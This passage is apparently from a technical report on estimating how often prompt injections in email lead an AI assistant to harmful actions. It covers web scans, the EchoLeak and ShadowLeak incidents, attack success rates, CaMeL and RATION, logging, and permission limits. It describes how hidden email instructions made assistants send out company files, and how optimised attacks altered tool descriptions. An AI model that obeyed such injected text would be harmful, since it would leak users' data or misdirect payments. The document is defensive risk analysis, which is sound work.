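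Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a similar scan of the same archive. Pattern matching found candidate pages, the Gemini model classified their intent, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Google found few sophisticated attacks, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, so even a good count soon goes out of date. Google doesn't publish the number of cases, so readers can't calculate what share of pages are malicious.

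Neither web study can supply the 1 in 1,000 figure for email. An email's sender chooses who receives it, whereas a web page reaches only people who visit it, and spam filters remove some emails before the assistant reads them. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login.

#### Counting injections in a company's own mail

Microsoft announced that its Defender email filter would label messages it identifies as prompt injection, with worldwide release planned for September 2026. These labels can help a company estimate its yearly risk more accurately, provided it corrects for false alarms and missed injections.

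Suppose the filter labels 30 of 20,000 emails as injections and a person confirms that 18 are real. The company also sends itself known injections, and the filter catches 60% of them. The 20,000 emails then contained about 18/0.6, or 30, real injections. If the filter removes the ones it catches, the formula should use the 12 that reach the assistant. Chance alone gives the count of 18 a 95% interval of about 11 to 28. The known injections also need to resemble real ones, or the 60% will be wrong.

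### What incidents can and can't supply

In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Phishing Tackle says an attacker only had to send an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. According to Hive Security, Copilot could then send company files to the attacker during a routine summary of the mailbox, even if the user never opened the email. Darktrace describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in a ChatGPT agent connected to email. It became public in September 2025, and OpenAI has fixed it. In March 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported that text in an email could also alter Copilot's summaries.

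These cases show that an email can cause serious harm through a commercial product, but not how often that happens. EchoLeak and the attack on summaries were demonstrations by researchers. To calculate a rate, we would need the number of real thefts, the number of assistants exposed and the share of thefts that anyone noticed. The products also differ from the email assistant, since none of these reports describes a quarantined model between the email and the agent.

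A year without known incidents can be informative if a company knows its exposure. Suppose a company runs 1,000 assistants for a year, would notice half of all events, and notices none. The 95% upper bound is then 3/(1,000 × 0.5), or 0.006 events per assistant per year, which would contradict both 0.02 and 0.05. The bound is valid only if events are independent. If many events come from the same large campaign, a year without one would make the assistants look safer than they are.

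Published incident costs are a poor guide to severity. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. With that cost, the formula gives a loss of $130,000 to $295,000 a year for a single assistant. But most harmful deviations, such as a wrong payment or a misdirected email, are much smaller than a corporate data breach. A company would do better to list the actions its agent can take and estimate the cost of each.

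### What the published attack rates measure

Developers and security companies publish many attack success rates, but most are for models that both read the attacker's text and take actions. Cross reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for robustness against indirect injection, which implies a failure rate of 2.87%. An analyst can't enter that rate in a tree without knowing the attacker's methods and number of attempts.

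iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers tests by the security company Gray Swan. TechFeed describes a benchmark that Anthropic, Gray Swan and two government institutes developed. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. VentureBeat and Anthropic give results for older Claude models. *RATION*, a paper by Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, is mainly about limiting what agents may do, but it also tests two designs with isolation, CaMeL and Twin Agent.

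| Source | System | Attacker | Attack success rate | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iAfrica | Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 15 attacks | 2.3% | None reported |
| iAfrica | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Up to 15 attacks | 94.3% | None reported |
| TechFeed | Claude Opus 4.8 | One attempt; up to 15 | 0.5%; 5.5% | None reported |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.8, writing code | Adaptive, one attempt | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | None reported |
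| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with newer safeguards | None reported |
| Du and colleagues | CaMeL on the DTap benchmark | Attacks written by an AI agent | 28.4% | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | Twin Agent on DTap | Attacks written by an AI agent | 20.5% | Yes |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | CaMeL in each of several agents | Benchmark attacks | 0.2% | Yes |

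The attacker and the setting can matter as much as the model. A single attempt on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time in one test and 7.03% in another. Gemini 4 Argon's attack success rate was 2.3% within 15 attacks, but Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker succeeded against the same model in 34% of scenarios when it had 320 attempts.

The result for CaMeL on DTap is the most worrying for an isolated agent. Across DTap's 14 kinds of work, attacks on an agent without defences succeeded 38.7% of the time, and CaMeL prevented only about a quarter of those successes. If the email assistant failed as often as CaMeL did, 20 injected emails would cause between five and six harmful events a year instead of 0.05. That is far above the range in the simulation, so a company shouldn't rely on that range without testing its own agent against similar attacks.

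CaMeL may have failed on DTap because attackers corrupted values inside actions the plan allowed, which isolation alone doesn't stop. The policies may also have been a poor fit for DTap's tools. Either explanation would make it hard to apply the result to an assistant with fewer permissions.

Low attack success rates also need scrutiny. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, attacks on CaMeL succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks.

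The summarizing test in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* is better suited to the quarantined model alone. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models that received plain text followed the injection up to 8% of the time. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure remained visible. The 10% assumed in the tree is therefore cautious for ordinary web injections, but not for an attacker who adapts.

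### The log a deployer should keep

A company can fill many of the remaining gaps from its own records if it logs what happened at every stage. An ordinary security log records only that the filter blocked an email, not whether the planner would have followed the injection, so the company can't use it to tell whether the two safeguards tend to fail together.

The company can find out by replaying each attack in a test copy of the agent, with simulated tools and with each safeguard recording its decision without blocking anything. For every attack, the log should contain:

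- the route it took, and a label for its family, so that near-identical emails don't count as independent evidence
- the quarantined model's answer, and its answer to a clean version of the email
- the filter's score and verdict on that answer
- the planner's next step, the full details of any tool call and the monitor's decision
- any referral to a human, the decision and the time the person took
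- the final action and any harm that came to light later
- the exact versions of the models, prompts, filter and policy, including the model name that the service returned with each answer

The family label matters because attackers reuse text heavily. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of test attacks may just contain the same attack many times.

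Referrals need their own entry so an analyst can count careful refusals as catches and approvals given within a second or two as misses.

#### Near misses arrive sooner than harm

A near miss is an attack that got past every safeguard except the last. For 100 email assistants that each receive 20 injected emails a year, the two versions of the text route predict very different numbers:

| Event per year on the text route | Independent failures | Correlated failures |
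|---|---|---|
| Planner follows the injection and requests a harmful call | 4 | 58 |
| Monitor admits the call | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Counting the harmful calls that the monitor received would distinguish the two versions within a few months, while counting only those it let through could take a year or more. A record of near misses can therefore help correct an estimate before anyone suffers harm.

A tester can also use the log to check for configuration errors by putting a unique code in some harmless emails and searching the planner's input for it. If the code appears in a raw email rather than in an approved handoff, the isolation has failed, even if no one attacked the agent.

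### Updating the estimate and discarding old data

An analyst can update each factor separately. For the share of injected emails, the starting belief might be a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates, with a mean of 1 in 1,000 and the weight of only half an injection in 500 emails. If the company then confirms six injections in 20,000 emails, the new estimate is

(0.5 + 6) / (500 + 20,000),

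or about 1 in 3,150. The 95% range runs from about 1 in 8,200 to 1 in 1,700. With 0.0025 harmful deviations per injected email, the yearly figure falls from 0.05 to about 0.016.

Test and real-use counts for a safeguard can be added the same way. If the monitor admitted 15 of 291 harmful calls in tests and then none of 40 in real use, the combined miss rate is 15/331, or 4.5%. This is reasonable only if the real calls resemble those in the tests. For the share of injections, recent months should count more than older ones, because campaigns start and stop. The phishing campaign Microsoft reported used invisible characters at high volume for about three months and then largely dropped them.

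A change of model can make old counts misleading. Suppose the old quarantined model obeyed 200 of 2,000 injections, and its replacement obeys 6 of 300. Pooling all the trials gives 9.0%, although the new model's own rate is 2.0%. At the old rate, 30 of the 300 new injections would be expected to succeed, so a result of 6 is strong evidence that the rate has changed, and the analyst should drop the old counts. If the new model had obeyed 27, pooling would have been reasonable.

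For this check, the company needs a set of stored attacks to rerun after every change. It also needs to add new attacks, since developers may train later models to resist the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests. TechFeed reports that Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated it.

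Which records remain useful depends on what changed:

| Change | Records to replace | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New quarantined model | Its failure rates, and those of the filter and planner on its answers | Monitor's decisions on identical calls |
| New filter or threshold | Filter's misses, and the planner's responses to what now gets through | Quarantined model's answers, to run through the new filter |
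| New planner | Its plans, its responses to handoffs and the calls it requests | Quarantined model's answers to the same questions |
| New monitor policy | Monitor's decisions | Saved calls, to run through the new policy |

A new quarantined model affects the filter's figures because the filter receives different answers, and the injections that fool the new model may be harder to detect.

Companies can't assume a newer version is safer. Zorz reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Changes to safeguards can matter more than changes to the model. In Anthropic's browser tests with the old safeguards, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.6% on Claude Opus 4.5. Updating the safeguards on Opus 4.5 cut its rate to 1.4%. A record that names only the model would mix the 7.6% and 1.4% results.

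### Using the figure to set permissions

Even a rough yearly figure can show which permission is too broad. Suppose that each harmful choice on the email assistant's typed route releases a $5,000 payment. The original tree gives this route a probability of 0.001 per injected email, so 20 such emails a year would cause an expected 0.02 wrong payments and a $100 loss. Limiting automatic payments to $200 would reduce the expected loss to $4 a year.

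The limit reduces the loss by the same factor against a stronger attacker. If the quarantined model always returns the attacker's choice, the route's probability rises to 0.05, or one wrong payment a year, and the limit reduces the loss from $5,000 to $200. A company can justify the limit without knowing which attacker it faces, though it also needs a limit on the yearly total to stop repeated small payments.

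RATION enforces limits of this kind while an agent works. Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, base it on quantitative risk-based access control, in which a system adds up the risk of successive actions and compares the total with a threshold. This form of access control dates to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientific advisers to the US government.

Before a task starts, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails. It also assigns the task to a category. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone, and the amount of text the model processes. Du and colleagues set each threshold at the 95th percentile of earlier runs without attacks.

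Ordinary code then checks every proposed call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed one of the three thresholds, the code pauses it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half. A threshold of four calls would reach 13.5 after three pauses, so this mechanism slows a persistent agent but doesn't stop it.

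On DTap, RATION lowered the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. On three other benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The next table shows the effect of adding the controls one at a time.

| Controls in use | Attack success, AgentDyn | Attack success, DTap telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
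| Explicit limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Explicit limits on totals as well | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| List of permitted tools as well | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| The three thresholds as well | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Most of the protection came from the user's request. The thresholds learned from earlier runs helped on AgentDyn but stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks.

Du and colleagues also optimised attacks against RATION, raising the success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%.

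RATION measures "risk" by counting calls or text, so its figure isn't a probability of harm and can't go into the yearly formula. Sending 20 harmless emails uses more of the allowance than sending one secret to an attacker. A company could instead set the allowance in dollars and charge each action the estimated probability that it is a harmful deviation, multiplied by the cost of the harm. The logs described above would supply those estimates, but the result would be imprecise while the share of injected emails remains so uncertain. RATION's agent also reads untrusted text directly, so an isolated agent would need its own tests.

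### Data for each basic event

The table lists the basic events in the email tree, with the figures from the original version.

| Basic event | Figure in the tree | Data needed | Data available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined model obeys the injection | 0.10 | Tests on real and adaptive injections, for the exact model version | Partial: up to 8% for smaller models on real web injections (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*) |
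| Filter misses it | 0.10 | Misses among answers from a model that has obeyed | Indirect: released detectors missed 22% to 97% of injections in the original documents (Biswas) |
| Planner follows it | 0.20 | Responses to injections that got past the model and the filter | Indirect: a test with two agents tracked a code rather than obedience (Wang) |
| Monitor admits the resulting call | 0.05 | Decisions on harmful calls that injections produced, under the company's own policy | Partial: about 2% and 9% with two small models and a different policy (Aljumaily and colleagues) |
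| Quarantined model returns a wrong choice | 0.02 | Tests on the company's own questions and lists | Partial: 1.8%, or 3.5% after adaptive rewriting, for one product (Wu and Lim) |
| Choice leads to a harmful permitted action | 0.05 | Share of tasks whose plan and policy allow a harmful choice | Obtainable from the company's own plans and policies, without attacks |
| Raw text reaches the planner | 0.0005 | Audits of many deployments, or coded emails in one | Obtainable for one deployment from its own tests; a general rate needs many companies' audits |
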